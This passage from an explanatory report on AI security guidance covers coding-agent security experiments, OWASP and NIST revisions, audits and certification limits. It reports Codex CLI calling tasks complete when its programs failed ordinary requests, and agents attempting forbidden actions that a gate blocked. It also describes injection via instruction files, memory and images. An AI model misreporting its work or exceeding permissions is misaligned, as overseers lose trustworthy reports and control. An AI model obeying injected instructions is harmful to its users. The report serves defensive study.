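Four later experiments compared code written with and without security instructions. *Can Security Rules Make AI Generated Code Safer?* (Bartlett) reports Cisco's own test of CodeGuard. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) gave models requirements from a catalogue Farinha designed. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) added one sentence telling agents to follow security best practices and avoid common vulnerabilities. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) tested a one-page instruction file. The baseline in each row below is the same model or agent without the instructions.

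| Experiment | Models and tasks | Effect on security | Effect on working code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartlett | GPT-5; 2,717 short coding prompts | Warnings from code scanners fell from 415 to 264 | Not tested |
| Farinha, DualGauge test | Claude Opus 4.7; 59 Python tasks | Programs passing every security test rose from 26 to 46 | Programs passing every functional test fell from 25 to 20 |
| Farinha, BaxBench | Claude Opus 4.5; 28 web applications | Secure share of working programs rose from 65% to 86% | Working programs fell from 26 to 21 |
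| Sun and colleagues | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3; 96 tasks based on AutoBaxBuilder's | Share of programs both working and secure rose substantially for all three | Included in the security result |
| Dhuri | Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, and OpenCode with DeepSeek; 12 to 20 small projects each | No real flaws of the kinds checked, with or without the file | Share of functional tests passed fell from 98.2% to 90.9% |

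The BaxBench result from Farinha looks better than it is. The share of working programs that were secure rose from 65% (17 of 26) to 86% (18 of 21), mainly because fewer programs worked. Only one more program was both working and secure. If 26 programs had still worked and 18 had been secure, the share would have been 69%.

Some of those failures may be due more to the test than to the code. Six programs that had worked without the requirements failed with them, four because they were stricter than the test allowed for. One required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test used "pass1". Farinha reasonably regards this as a flaw in the test, but the same rule would stop a retailer's existing customers with short passwords from logging in. On DualGauge, the number of programs that passed both kinds of test rose from 12 to 18, which could still be chance in a sample of 59.

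Sun and colleagues provide stronger evidence that instructions help, because they count a program as a success only if it both works and resists the attacks. An assistant can't improve its score by writing secure code that doesn't run. Their result also suggests that even a general reminder, which takes almost no effort to add, is worth including.

Existing code can matter more than the reminder. In a second experiment, agents filled in missing parts of real C and C++ projects. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote secure code 91% of the time when similar code elsewhere in the project was secure, but only 42% of the time when it was insecure. With the reminder, the figures were 100% and 68%. A team with old, insecure code may therefore gain more by fixing that code than by adding instructions.

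When the researchers asked three agents to review their own flawed code, the agents identified the specific flaw they had copied in about 70% of cases on average. This supports OpenSSF's advice to ask the assistant to find problems in its answer and then improve it, although the experiment didn't test whether the agents could fix the flaws they found.

CodeGuard's results are harder to interpret. A scanner can raise false alarms and miss real flaws, and code that does nothing useful may produce no warnings. Most of the code also had no warnings to begin with. In the largest set of prompts, the share without warnings rose from 91.2% to 93.1%. The result is more convincing because warnings fell by 59% and 29% on two outside sets of prompts, as well as by 39% on the prompts that Cisco had written to match its rules.

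Dhuri's agents wrote no real flaws of the kinds checked even without the file, so the file had no room to improve their results. Harder tasks may leave more room. In Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark*, which uses real-world tasks, the assistant Cursor with GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% for working code and 24% for secure code in April 2026. Endor Labs, a security vendor, later found that some newer models' scores were inflated, partly because the models recalled published fixes. Compagna (2026) reports in *Recall, Not Reasoning* that the gap between scores for working code and secure code remained after the correction.

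The instructions also need to fit the task. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) compares warnings about weaknesses relevant to a task with warnings about random weaknesses. In one set of Python tasks, 90.8% of the code was safe with relevant warnings and 40.1% with random ones. On BaxBench, the relevant warnings improved security but slightly reduced the amount of working code.

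Even a good instruction doesn't work like the check in the payment system. Dhuri put a gate, a program that blocks forbidden requests, between three of the agents and a simulated service. The agents attempted something forbidden in 5 of 90 runs, three without the instruction file and two with it, and the gate blocked every attempt. These numbers are too small to show whether the file made a difference. The vendors' permission prompts were switched off, so the experiment doesn't show how often such attempts would succeed in normal use.

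### Risks of building rules into software

A faulty rule can spread quickly because teams often copy instruction files from one project to another. One rule in Dhuri's file required a unique key for any operation a program might retry, such as a payment, so that repeating the request doesn't repeat its effect. Another required the agents to implement exactly what each task specified. Codex CLI required the key even for operations whose tasks didn't mention one, so its programs rejected ordinary requests. The share of functional tests it passed fell from 99.0% to 67.7%, while the other three agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 percentage points.

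Codex CLI reported several of these tasks as complete because its own tests passed, so a team that relied on that report would have missed the problem. Before adopting a shared rule, a team should therefore run its own tests with the assistant it uses. The retailer already has suitable tests for the refund check, such as the request for £50.01.

Gaps in a rule set also spread to the software built from it. For one BaxBench application, Farinha's catalogue supplied 41 requirements, but none dealt with text-matching patterns that can take a very long time to run. An attack on that weakness succeeded against the resulting program.

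Attackers may also try to change the assistant's instructions. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* warns that a malicious contribution to a project, or the assistant itself, can alter an instruction file and so affect all the code written afterwards. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) reports that hidden characters in such files have already manipulated the code that assistants write, and recommends that teams sign, review and track changes to the files as they would for source code. The retailer could require its lead programmer to approve every change and prevent the assistant's account from editing the file.

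A company can also become dependent on one vendor's format. Plain-language instructions are fairly easy to move. Dhuri, for example, only had to save the same text under four file names. A run-time rule is harder to move if it refers to tools or settings that exist in only one product. The retailer can reduce this risk by keeping the requirement and its tests separate from any product's settings. If it changes products, it has to rewrite the rule but can check the new version with the same tests.

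Many security rules are hard to turn into settings. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (Yan, 2026) examined 481 public instruction files for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. Only about 4% to 16% of the security rules found had a matching built-in control, depending on how exact the match had to be. The assistant's settings can block the command in "Never run npm publish", which would release a software package to the public. But "never put customer secrets in logs" requires someone to decide what counts as a secret. Both rules are written as ordinary sentences, so a developer can't tell from the file which one the software will enforce.

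Yan's figures cover only one product, and the search method found about two-thirds of the security rules in a sample of files. The figures also exclude controls that need extra code, such as a scanner that checks for passwords before a programmer saves a change. Software could therefore enforce more of these rules than the figures suggest, although a scanner can miss some passwords.

Yes-or-no rules can also discard context that a person would consider, so the retailer's checklist sends refunds for closed cards to an employee. Claude Code's permission rules similarly include "ask" as well as "allow" and "deny".

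## Keeping guidance current

Models, attacks and laws keep changing, so the retailer has to keep reviewing its checklist, and publishers have to keep revising the documents it is based on.

### Why guidance goes out of date

New capabilities can make sound advice inadequate. Companies used to control a chatbot's costs by limiting how many requests each user could send. That worked while requests cost roughly the same, but one request to an agent can set off hundreds of operations. According to Invicti, OWASP no longer considers request limits enough, and its 2026 list also calls for spending caps and limits on how much text a model processes. New attacks have a similar effect. A filter that reads only an email's text will miss an instruction hidden in an attached image. New laws can add duties even if the technology stays the same, as the EU's reporting rules did in September 2026.

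Vendors can also undermine a rule by changing a default setting. Suppose the retailer's agent starts each email with no memory of the last one, and the provider then switches on memory between sessions. As Invicti points out, an injected instruction saved to memory affects every later session that reads it. One malicious email could then change the replies to other customers, even though nobody at the retailer had changed a setting.

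In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI. Those theorems show that any consistent set of rules powerful enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. NIST says the proof supports continuously monitoring and updating AI systems. A company still has to decide how often to do this, based on how quickly its system changes.

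### What lasts and what doesn't

When NIST first invited comments on its taxonomy in 2023, it asked which countermeasures would "withstand the test of time". Least privilege is a good candidate because security engineers have recommended it since the 1970s. Limiting an account's permissions works the same way whether an employee, a chatbot or an agent uses the account. Human approval of high-stakes actions should also last, because it doesn't depend on how an attacker fooled the model. OWASP's 2026 list similarly advises developers to build the surrounding system so that "nothing important breaks" when the model is fooled.

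Advice about particular attacks and models goes out of date much faster. An attack phrase that works on one model may fail on its successor, and a filter trained on last year's injections may miss this year's. The retailer can test each item on its checklist by asking whether it would still hold if the provider replaced the model. The £50 refund limit would still hold because the payment system enforces it. The checklist records the model's version beside the latest injection test results because those results wouldn't hold for a replacement.

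### How publishers revise their documents

| Document | Versions so far | What prompts a new version | Who does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST taxonomy | January 2024, March 2025, draft in November 2026 | New attacks, countermeasures and terms | NIST staff and outside co-authors |
| OWASP list for language models | August 2023, November 2024, August 2026 | New risks and, since 2026, incident data | Volunteers |
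| MITRE ATLAS | Numbered releases, usually several a year | New techniques and case studies | MITRE staff, with outside contributors |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | October 2026 | A review within five years, or an earlier proposal | Experts from national bodies |
| ETSI baseline standard | Specification in April 2025, European Standard in December 2025 | A decision by ETSI's members | Members' experts |

In March 2025, NIST planned to update its taxonomy every year. The first two editions were 14 months apart, and the next draft came more than 19 months later, on 9 November 2026. The gaps between OWASP's editions were about 15 months and then 20. Both publishers took longer over the latest revision, although AI was not changing more slowly.

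NIST introduced a general index in the 2025 edition so that people could refer to a specific attack or countermeasure. The NIST draft's index of attacks on agents builds on that index and should let people refer to specific attacks on agents in a contract or an overlay. To prepare the draft, NIST reviewed the literature, consulted experts and used its own research.

Only two of the draft's five authors, Apostol Vassilev and Maia Hamin, work at NIST, according to the draft's publication page. The others work at Northeastern University, the voice AI company ElevenLabs and the UK AI Security Institute. Vassilev and Alina Oprea, of Northeastern, also wrote the 2023 draft, so the project has kept some of its expertise but may depend heavily on two people. NIST is taking comments until 18 December and may still change the text. Until NIST publishes the final version, the retailer can use the draft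 for ideas but should cite the 2025 edition in contracts.

MITRE can add to ATLAS without revising the rest of it, as it did in autumn 2025 with techniques for attacking AI agents. ISO asks its member countries at least every five years whether to confirm, revise or withdraw a standard, so the first review of ISO/IEC 27090 is due by October 2031. If a revision began only then and took as long as the first edition, it would appear in late 2035. The committee can start sooner, and for this subject it probably should. ETSI can revise a document whenever its members agree to. The middle part of its three-part version numbers changes when the technical content does, so readers can tell a new requirement from a corrected typo.

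Governments prompt some revisions too. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from its general framework for managing AI risks, *AI RMF 1.0* (2023). The framework now carries a notice that a revision is in progress. OWASP's 2026 list links all ten of its risks, including one called misinformation, to that framework. If NIST removes the word, a reader who follows the link to the newest version may not find the matching passage.

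The same plan led to a May 2026 workshop on AI incidents, with more than 400 participants. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) reports that future work includes updating the agency's guidelines on responding to cyber incidents.

### The changing meaning of LLM06

OWASP numbers the entries on its language-model list by rank, so a code can refer to a different risk when the order changes. Between the 2025 and 2026 editions, eight of the ten codes changed meaning, all except LLM01 (prompt injection) and LLM02 (sensitive information disclosure).

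If the retailer's policy said only that "the agent shall have controls for LLM06", an assessor would check different controls depending on which edition she was using.

| Edition | Meaning of LLM06 | What the assessor would check |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Sensitive information disclosure | Limits on order lookups and replies |
| 2025 | Excessive agency | The £50 refund limit and the agent's permissions |
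| 2026 | Unbounded consumption | The £30 daily cap on the model bill |

If the retailer wrote the policy with the 2025 list in mind and the assessor used the 2026 list, she could find the £30 cap and pass the agent without checking refunds.

This confusion already appears in public writing. On a Taiwanese IT forum, *Day 6｜OWASP LLM Top 10 對照 GCP Security 控制項* (Fngi, 2026) listed LLM06 as excessive agency on 6 August. Four weeks later, *OWASP Top 10 for LLM (2026)是什麼？* (chichi0513, 2026) listed it as unbounded consumption. Each was right about the edition it described, but neither included the year in the code.

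The retailer should write "LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency" and keep a copy of that edition. Including the title helps a reader spot a mistyped number. The edition matters because OWASP may widen an entry without renaming it, as it did with prompt injection. According to Invicti, OWASP now takes a similar approach in its own list, where it has replaced the links under each entry with one appendix that names the version of every framework it cites.

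Including the year also makes it safer to update old references. Without it, a programmer might replace every "LLM06" with "LLM03", the new code for excessive agency, and then every "LLM03" with "LLM04", the new code for supply chain. The second step would also change the references she had just corrected. With the year included, the second step would replace only "LLM03:2025" and leave "LLM03:2026" unchanged.

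MITRE avoids the problem by giving each ATLAS technique an identifier that doesn't depend on rank. Prompt injection remains AML.T0051 however common it becomes.

Readers may also struggle to find out which edition is current. OWASP's page for the 2026 list is dated 3 August, but Eric (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, found that the project's main page still presented the 2025 edition as the latest on 5 and 12 August. OWASP's press announcement came on 2 September. Edition years are also a poor guide to publication dates, since the cover of the 2025 edition is dated 18 November 2024.

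Third-party articles are even less reliable. In October, *Guide to the OWASP LLM Top 10* (Simpson, 2026) still listed model theft as a risk, although neither of the two latest editions of the Top 10 has an entry by that name. AI Security Wire's *NIST Publishes AI RMF 2.0 with New Guidance on Adversarial Machine Learning* describes a second version of NIST's framework, but NIST's page lists the revision as still in progress. Readers should therefore check the publisher's list of releases and open the document itself.

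Reviewing the checklist every six months is probably enough for the retailer if it also does so after events such as a new model or tool, a changed default, an incident, a change in the law, or a new edition of any document the checklist cites. The lead programmer can subscribe to announcements from the provider and the publishers, but someone else should receive them too in case she leaves.

### When the official vocabulary changes

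On 20 October 2026, NIST renamed its overlay project from Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS). An executive order of 29 September had required federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". NIST did not change documents it had already issued, so the January outline keeps its old title while the project page uses the new terms.

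The concept paper and the outline appear under "COSAiS", but future drafts may appear under "COSIS", so a search for only one name may miss some of the documents. "SI" is an awkward search term at a measurement agency because it also stands for the International System of Units, the modern metric system.

Companies can't always find new versions by watching document numbers. The taxonomy's 2025 edition is NIST AI 100-2e2025, but the new draft is SP 2400-102e2026. A company that watches only for new documents numbered "AI 100-2" could miss it.

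Renamed web pages can also mislead people about when an agency adopted a term. NIST's general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), keeps its original publication date, but NIST last modified it on 30 September 2026, the day after the order. A citation with the current title and the original date would make it look as if NIST was using the new term in 2017.

The order changed the term for AI but not its legal meaning. NIH's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a notice from the US medical research agency, uses the existing legal definition of AI with "[Super]" in place of "artificial". DiMolfetta and Heckman (2026), in *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*, report that the department is also preserving legal language and historical records. A company outside the government should need only a glossary entry giving both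 terms. It can keep writing "AI" in its own policies but should copy official titles exactly and search for both terms.

### Abandoned documents

Publishers don't always announce that they have stopped maintaining a document. NIST published a draft taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), in October 2019 and closed comments in January 2020. More than three years later, it added a note to the draft's page saying that another draft had made it obsolete. Until then, a reader could reasonably have expected a final version.

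Under OWASP's *Project Policy* (2021), a project should aim for at least one release a year, post the date and version of its activity, and name two to five leaders with their email addresses. Leaders should answer messages within nine business days, so the retailer could write to a project before relying on its document and treat two weeks of silence as a warning. Dead links are another warning, especially if they lead to the project's own files.

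OWASP's Top 5 Machine Learning Risks project fails some of these tests. It promised an annual release, but its old wiki page has news from 2017 and 2018 and "TBD" where the download should be. The page for another project, the Machine Learning Security Top 10, describes the work as a draft "being modified frequently". A dated list of releases is better evidence of activity, because an undated phrase like that could stay on the page for years after the last change.

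No single test shows conclusively whether guidance is still current. OWASP's language-model list went 20 months without a new edition, but the wider project published the list for agents in that time. NIST published its general security handbook in 2006 and released the first draft revision in October (NIST, 2026). An explanation of risk management may still be useful after 20 years, but a list of injection attacks would not be. OpenWallet Foundation's *Archiving Inactive Repositories* allows for such differences. The foundation may archive a software project after 12 months without a release or six months without code changes, but it notifies the maintainers first and generally keeps the project if they ask.

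Volunteer projects are vulnerable when a leader changes jobs or loses interest. OWASP tries to find new leaders for an inactive project, then either reactivates or dissolves it. Its open licences also let other people continue the work under a different name. Buyers of an ISO standard don't have that right, but ISO is less likely to neglect a document because its rules require periodic reviews.

For government documents, the main risks are lost staff and shifting priorities. The federal staff cuts of 2025 affected NIST, and its taxonomy draft and overlays have come later than planned. But NIST released the handbook revision, the report on AI incidents and the taxonomy draft between 12 October and 9 November 2026, so it can still produce security guidance. The delays could come from a shortage of experts, work on other documents or difficult subject matter, and publication dates alone can't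 show which. NIST could help readers plan by publishing how many people work on each document and when it expects the next version.

### How often to change

Auditors and buyers need guidance that stays the same long enough to use. Suppose a buyer has 40 suppliers and needs three days to compare each one's controls with a new edition. Annual editions would require 120 days of work a year, and monthly editions 1,440. Frequent changes can also be unfair, since two suppliers with identical systems might get different results if an assessor visited them a month apart.

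Guidance that rarely changes can require checks that no longer protect anyone. It can also give a company a reason to ignore a new attack until the next edition mentions it. This matters more for AI than for a subject such as server room locks, because a provider can replace a model several times between editions.

Publishers can make changes easier for users by giving them time to adapt. The payment card industry published version 4.0 of PCI DSS in March 2022 and let merchants use the previous version for another two years. Many of the new requirements became mandatory only a year after that. Three years is too long to wait for a fix to an attack that criminals are already using, so a publisher also needs a quicker way to issue warnings.

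The retailer can do something similar in its contract with the provider. The contract could name the 2025 edition of a document, allow six months to move to a new edition, and require the provider to report any change to the model or its default settings before the change takes effect. For an urgent security fix, the provider could make the change first and tell the retailer the same day.

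## Checking compliance and measuring whether it helps

The retailer's contract with its provider names the 2025 edition of a document, but this protects the retailer only if the provider follows it. Someone has to check, using anything from a form that the provider fills in to a visit from an outside auditor. Even a provider that meets every requirement could suffer as many successful attacks as before if the requirements address the wrong weaknesses. Companies have many ways to check compliance, but few researchers have studied whether complying reduces harm.

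### Who does the checking

In a self-assessment, the retailer's own lead programmer can send the £50.01 test refund in a few minutes, and she knows about other routes to the money that an outsider might never find. But she wrote the code, so she will tend to test the cases she already had in mind. She may also be reluctant to tell the finance director that the limit has failed. Having the IT manager run the tests would cost almost nothing and reduce this problem.

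A supplier that fills in a customer's questionnaire is still judging itself. Suppose the retailer sends its provider all 320 questions from the Cloud Security Alliance. Answering them at five minutes each would take about 27 hours, so a provider with thousands of customers will probably send everyone the same prepared answers. The retailer might learn more from five questions that ask for evidence, such as the date and results of the last injection test.

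An outside auditor has less reason to be lenient, but usually checks only a sample. The retailer makes about 3,650 refunds above £50 a year. If 2% of them went out without approval and an auditor checked 25 at random, she would have about a 60% chance (0.98^25) of missing every unapproved one. She would need to check around 150 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

An audit also describes the company only at the time of the visit. In *Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020), officials who oversee New York City's cyber security said their compliance team and several technicians spent about four months preparing for an inspection by three auditors under the US tax agency's rules. The paper also cites earlier work in which many organisations did their compliance tasks shortly before an audit and neglected them afterwards. The retailer's bookkeeper could likewise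 sign a year of Monday reports the week before the auditor came.

In accredited certification, a certification body audits the company and issues the certificate, and an accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, checks that the certification body is competent and impartial. ISO writes standards but doesn't issue certificates. The company pays its certification body and can choose another one next time, which gives the certification body a reason to be lenient. It also has a reason to be strict, because it could lose its accreditation.

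The table shows how each method might deal with the retailer's £50 limit.

| Method | Who judges | What it might establish | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The retailer's own staff | The payment system holds a £50.01 refund today | Routes to the money that the programmer didn't think of |
| Customer questionnaire | The supplier who answers it | A manager believes there is a limit | Whether the limit exists only in the model's instructions |
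| Outside audit | An auditor from another organisation | The refunds in the sample had approval | Rare breaches, and changes after the visit |
| Accredited certification | A certification body under an accreditation body's supervision | The retailer meets the requirements of a particular standard | The limit itself, if the standard doesn't call for one |

Checks that are more independent cost more, and they are not always more thorough on the risk that matters. For this risk, the programmer's own test is better evidence than a certificate that doesn't mention refunds, and a repeat of her test by an outsider would be better still.

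### What the certificates cover

ISO/IEC 42001 certification covers a management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to manage its AI. An auditor would check whether the retailer had assessed the agent's risks, chosen controls, made someone responsible for them, and corrected any problems it found. The retailer could pass with a refund limit of £50 or £5,000 if it had followed its own process for choosing the figure. The auditor doesn't have to test the agent by attacking it, and the certificate doesn't mean the agent is secure.

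A certificate for a management system can still be useful. A company that has to review its risks regularly is probably more likely to notice that it has started selling £400 furniture and that its refund limit no longer makes sense. But buyers should check the certificate's scope, because it may cover how a provider manages one product and not the model the retailer rents.

The certification built on OWASP's AI Exchange certifies people, not companies or products. *The AI Security Certification that the market will ask for*, a page by EXIN, the company that offers the exam, describes 40 questions in 90 minutes with a pass mark of 65%. The exam covers six domains, from organising AI security through threat modelling, controls and testing to privacy and regulation. Candidates need a background in either security or AI. Rob van der Veer, who founded the Exchange, designed the courseware, and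 EXIN set the launch for September 2026.

The exam questions describe a system and a threat and require a decision, which tests candidates better than reciting definitions would. A pass would suggest that a consultant could recognise indirect prompt injection in a description of the retailer's agent. It would be weaker evidence that she could find a weakness in the working agent, since the exam is on paper. EXIN admits that the certificate is new and not yet as well recognised as older ones. It is less careful in its advertising, which credits the Exchange with more than 40 pages of the EU AI Act's security guidance. That text went into a draft standard that was later rewritten, and some of it may have been removed.

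American accountants and a certification company have a scheme that pairs SOC 2, an established examination of a service company's controls, with AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, reports that the combination includes technical tests of agents, which the assessors repeat every quarter. If the retailer rented a complete refund agent instead of building its own, it would learn more from a recent result of these tests than from an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. It would still have to test the connection to its own payment system.

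ETSI has been slower to provide a way to assess its baseline standard. The companion document for assessors was still unfinished in January 2026, when ETSI published a separate specification, TS 104 008, on conformity assessment for AI in general. ETSI (2026) argues that audits at a single point in time no longer suffice for systems that change through updates and retraining, and sets out a method for automated, continuing assessment. The method covers quality, safety, transparency and governance as well as security, but a company has to get the requirements to assess against from elsewhere.

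The retailer could apply the idea on a small scale with a program that checks every night that each refund above £50 has an approver's name beside it, and sends a £50.01 request to a test copy of the payment system. The program would examine all 3,650 large refunds a year instead of 25, but it could check only what someone had turned into a rule. A refund with a name in the log would pass even if the employee had approved 40 refunds in a minute without reading them.

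### The presumption of conformity

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of cyber security, but only in general terms. A system that meets a harmonised standard gets a presumption of conformity with the requirements the standard covers. A company that sells software for screening job applicants' CVs could rely on that presumption instead of arguing from the Act's wording that its product is secure enough.

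An authority can still overturn the presumption with evidence that the product does not meet the requirements. The presumption also covers only what the standard covers, so following a cyber security standard does not show that the training data or human oversight is adequate.

For hiring software and most other uses on the Act's high-risk list, the provider does the assessment itself. The main exception is biometric systems, such as face recognition, where the provider needs an outside assessor unless it has fully applied harmonised standards. A presumption of conformity can therefore rest on a self-assessment and share its weaknesses. Someone who buys the CV software can't be sure that an independent person has tested it.

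Companies cannot yet use prEN 18282 to claim the presumption of conformity for cyber security, because the standard is still a draft. Publication is forecast for January 2027, but the presumption will start only when the EU cites the standard in the Official Journal. Companies can work from the draft in the meantime, but the text may change and they must show the authorities themselves that they comply.

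ETSI's baseline standard is already a finished European Standard, but EVS's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI)* (2025), the Estonian standards body's catalogue entry for it, lists no linked EU directive or regulation. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise that it follows the European Standard on AI security and still have no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. This matters little for the refund agent, but the retailer should ask suppliers about it when buying hiring software.

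### The American audit commitments

The United States has no equivalent of the harmonised standard for AI, but six of its largest AI companies have agreed to outside audits. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary deal on internal controls, audits and board oversight. It had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the government's AI task force.

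By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Each is also to announce by that date how it will introduce its technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

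The controls should ensure, among other things, that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". The accord is mainly about the models' own behaviour, but this requirement overlaps with AI security because an attacker could manipulate a model into doing this.

The companies have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor may sign a contract without knowing what she will audit against. The standards are also internal, so the six companies could write six different sets. An auditor might then confirm that each company does what it has promised, even though one has promised much less than another.

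Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline just by signing a contract.

Desai objects that the accord leaves open who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires, and how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm might help design a company's controls and then assess them. It could also agree to a scope that excludes the largest risks, and readers might take a favourable report as an endorsement of the whole system. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, and reports that explain what the auditor left out. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits, so stricter rules could bring her firm business. Her point about scope is still sound, and any buyer can check for this problem by reading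 what a report excludes.

Outside auditors could still be valuable because they can ask for internal test results and logs that customers never see. If the retailer's provider is one of the six, a good audit might reveal weak protection of the model's weights or poor monitoring. The retailer has to check for its own mistakes, such as giving its agent an employee's password, because the audit wouldn't reveal them.

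### What can go wrong under full compliance

A company that passes every check may still have serious weaknesses, because the standard itself may be wrong or incomplete. Stevens and colleagues looked for such flaws in three American standards: PCI DSS for payment cards, the tax agency's rules for protecting tax data, and rules for the electric grid. Six researchers with an average of 14 years' experience in security read the standards line by line and asked what could go wrong if an organisation did exactly what each standard required and nothing more. They kept only the concerns they all agreed on.

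The researchers found 148 concerns, 81 of them in the tax rules. For example, those rules don't require technicians to check a backup before restoring it after an attack, so they could restore the attacker's changes too. The rules also made users change their passwords regularly, which encourages people to write them down. Without that requirement, an organisation might have chosen a better policy. The rules require a review after any "significant change" but don't define the term, and NIST's outline for AI overlays has the same gap. They often don't specify who is responsible for a task, so a recruiter with no security training could do the review.

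PCI DSS's protections applied only to the part of the network that holds card data, so a company like the retailer could pass an audit with no security anywhere else. An attacker could then enter through an unprotected system and work towards the card data.

Four experts who worked with the standards checked 49 of the concerns. They confirmed 36 from their own experience, considered ten plausible elsewhere and rejected three. All four had seen auditors use the documents as line-by-line checklists, which supports the researchers' literal reading of them. Two of the experts, who reviewed the concerns about the tax rules, were New York officials with access to the relevant systems. They thought the problems were as severe as the researchers did, but less likely to occur.

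The confirmation rate of 73% probably doesn't apply to all 148 concerns, because the researchers deliberately gave the experts a disproportionate number of serious ones. In the tax rules, 15 of the 81 concerns were in the two highest risk levels, compared with 12 of the 20 the experts saw. The experts also knew organisations that did more than the standards required. New York rejected one concern because it always encrypts whole tax records, but the rules don't require this, so an organisation that did only the minimum would not have had that protection.

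The study's larger limitation is that it didn't compare organisations that follow the standards with organisations that don't. A company that ignored PCI DSS might have all the same weaknesses and many more. The study is good evidence that compliance doesn't guarantee security, but it can't show whether, or by how much, compliance improves it. Similarly, auditors certified Target, an American retail chain, under PCI DSS in September 2013, and it suffered a huge data breach that November, but one breach doesn't show how many others the standard prevented.

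The work led to a change in PCI DSS, even though the researchers found no clear process for reporting a flaw in a standard. Publishers of AI guidance could easily provide such a process, since they already collect comments on drafts.

### Measuring gaps in AI frameworks

*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (Madhavan, Yazdinejad and colleagues, 2025) applied the same kind of audit to three documents on AI: NIST's general framework for managing AI risks; a toolkit on AI and data protection from the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator; and ALTAI, an EU self-assessment list for trustworthy AI. Five researchers found 136 concerns, and four industry experts reviewed a selection of them. The researchers scored the risk of each concern by multiplying its probability, from 1 to 5, by its severity, from 1 to 4.

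The researchers' most striking claim is that the documents leave between 69% and 80% of high-risk concerns unaddressed, but their formula doesn't measure whether a document addresses a concern. It divides the number of concerns they rated high or extremely high by the total number of concerns in the same document. The counts in the text also give lower percentages than the reported ones.

| Document | All concerns | High or extremely high | Share from these counts | Reported share |
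|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | 78 | 49 | 63% | 69% |
| ICO toolkit | 30 | 19 | 63% | 80% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 61% | 75% |

By the researchers' own counts, the three documents score almost the same, and the ICO toolkit's poor result disappears. The measure would be misleading even with correct arithmetic. A document with one serious concern and no others would score 100%, while a document with 50 serious concerns and 50 minor ones would score 50% and look better.

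The examples of harm also don't show that the documents failed. To illustrate gaps in NIST's framework, the researchers cite a 2015 breach at the insurer Anthem and a 2017 leak at the internet company Cloudflare, both years before NIST published the framework in 2023. The incidents show what weak security can lead to, but no company could have prevented them by following a framework that didn't exist yet, or caused them by following it too literally.

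The three documents also weren't written as security standards, as Madhavan and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that many organisations use the documents that way, and the list of vague passages is useful to those organisations. For instance, NIST's framework refers to "acceptable limits" without defining them, so each company can choose limits it already meets. These figures are from the February 2025 version of the paper, which Madhavan and colleagues revised that July.

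This audit and the one by Stevens and colleagues both examine texts. Finding out whether guidance reduces harm requires studying what happens to the organisations that adopt it.

### Cyber Essentials and the insurance claims

Cyber Essentials is probably the best British example, because it has existed since 2014 and insurers have data on its users. A 2024 UK government evaluation cites a 2015 test of the scheme's technical controls by Such and colleagues. The controls mitigated 99% of the vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit from the internet, compared with none without the controls. This is good evidence that the controls work on the weaknesses tested, but it doesn't show how often attackers use those weaknesses or whether certified companies keep the controls running.

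The evaluation also surveyed the scheme's users, and 82% were confident that the controls protected them against common threats. This is weak evidence that the controls work, because people who have paid for a certificate may well feel confident in it. The users also thought it highly likely that they would have introduced the controls without the scheme. If they were right, the certificate itself changed little. The evaluators suspected that these organisations were already more security-minded than others, or were overconfident about what they would have done.

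The figure that gets the most attention is about insurance claims. In a speech marking the scheme's tenth anniversary, the UK cyber security minister, Feryal Clark, said certified organisations were 92% less likely to make a claim than uncertified ones. She treated this as proof that the scheme works.

A lower claim rate among certified companies doesn't prove that certification works, because companies choose whether to get certified. Suppose the certificate has no effect, and that 1% of careful companies and 10% of careless ones make a claim each year. If nine in ten certified companies are careful but only one in ten uncertified companies is, the certified group's claim rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%. The uncertified group's rate is 0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 10% = 9.1%. Certified companies would be 79% less likely to make a claim, entirely because more of them were careful to begin with.

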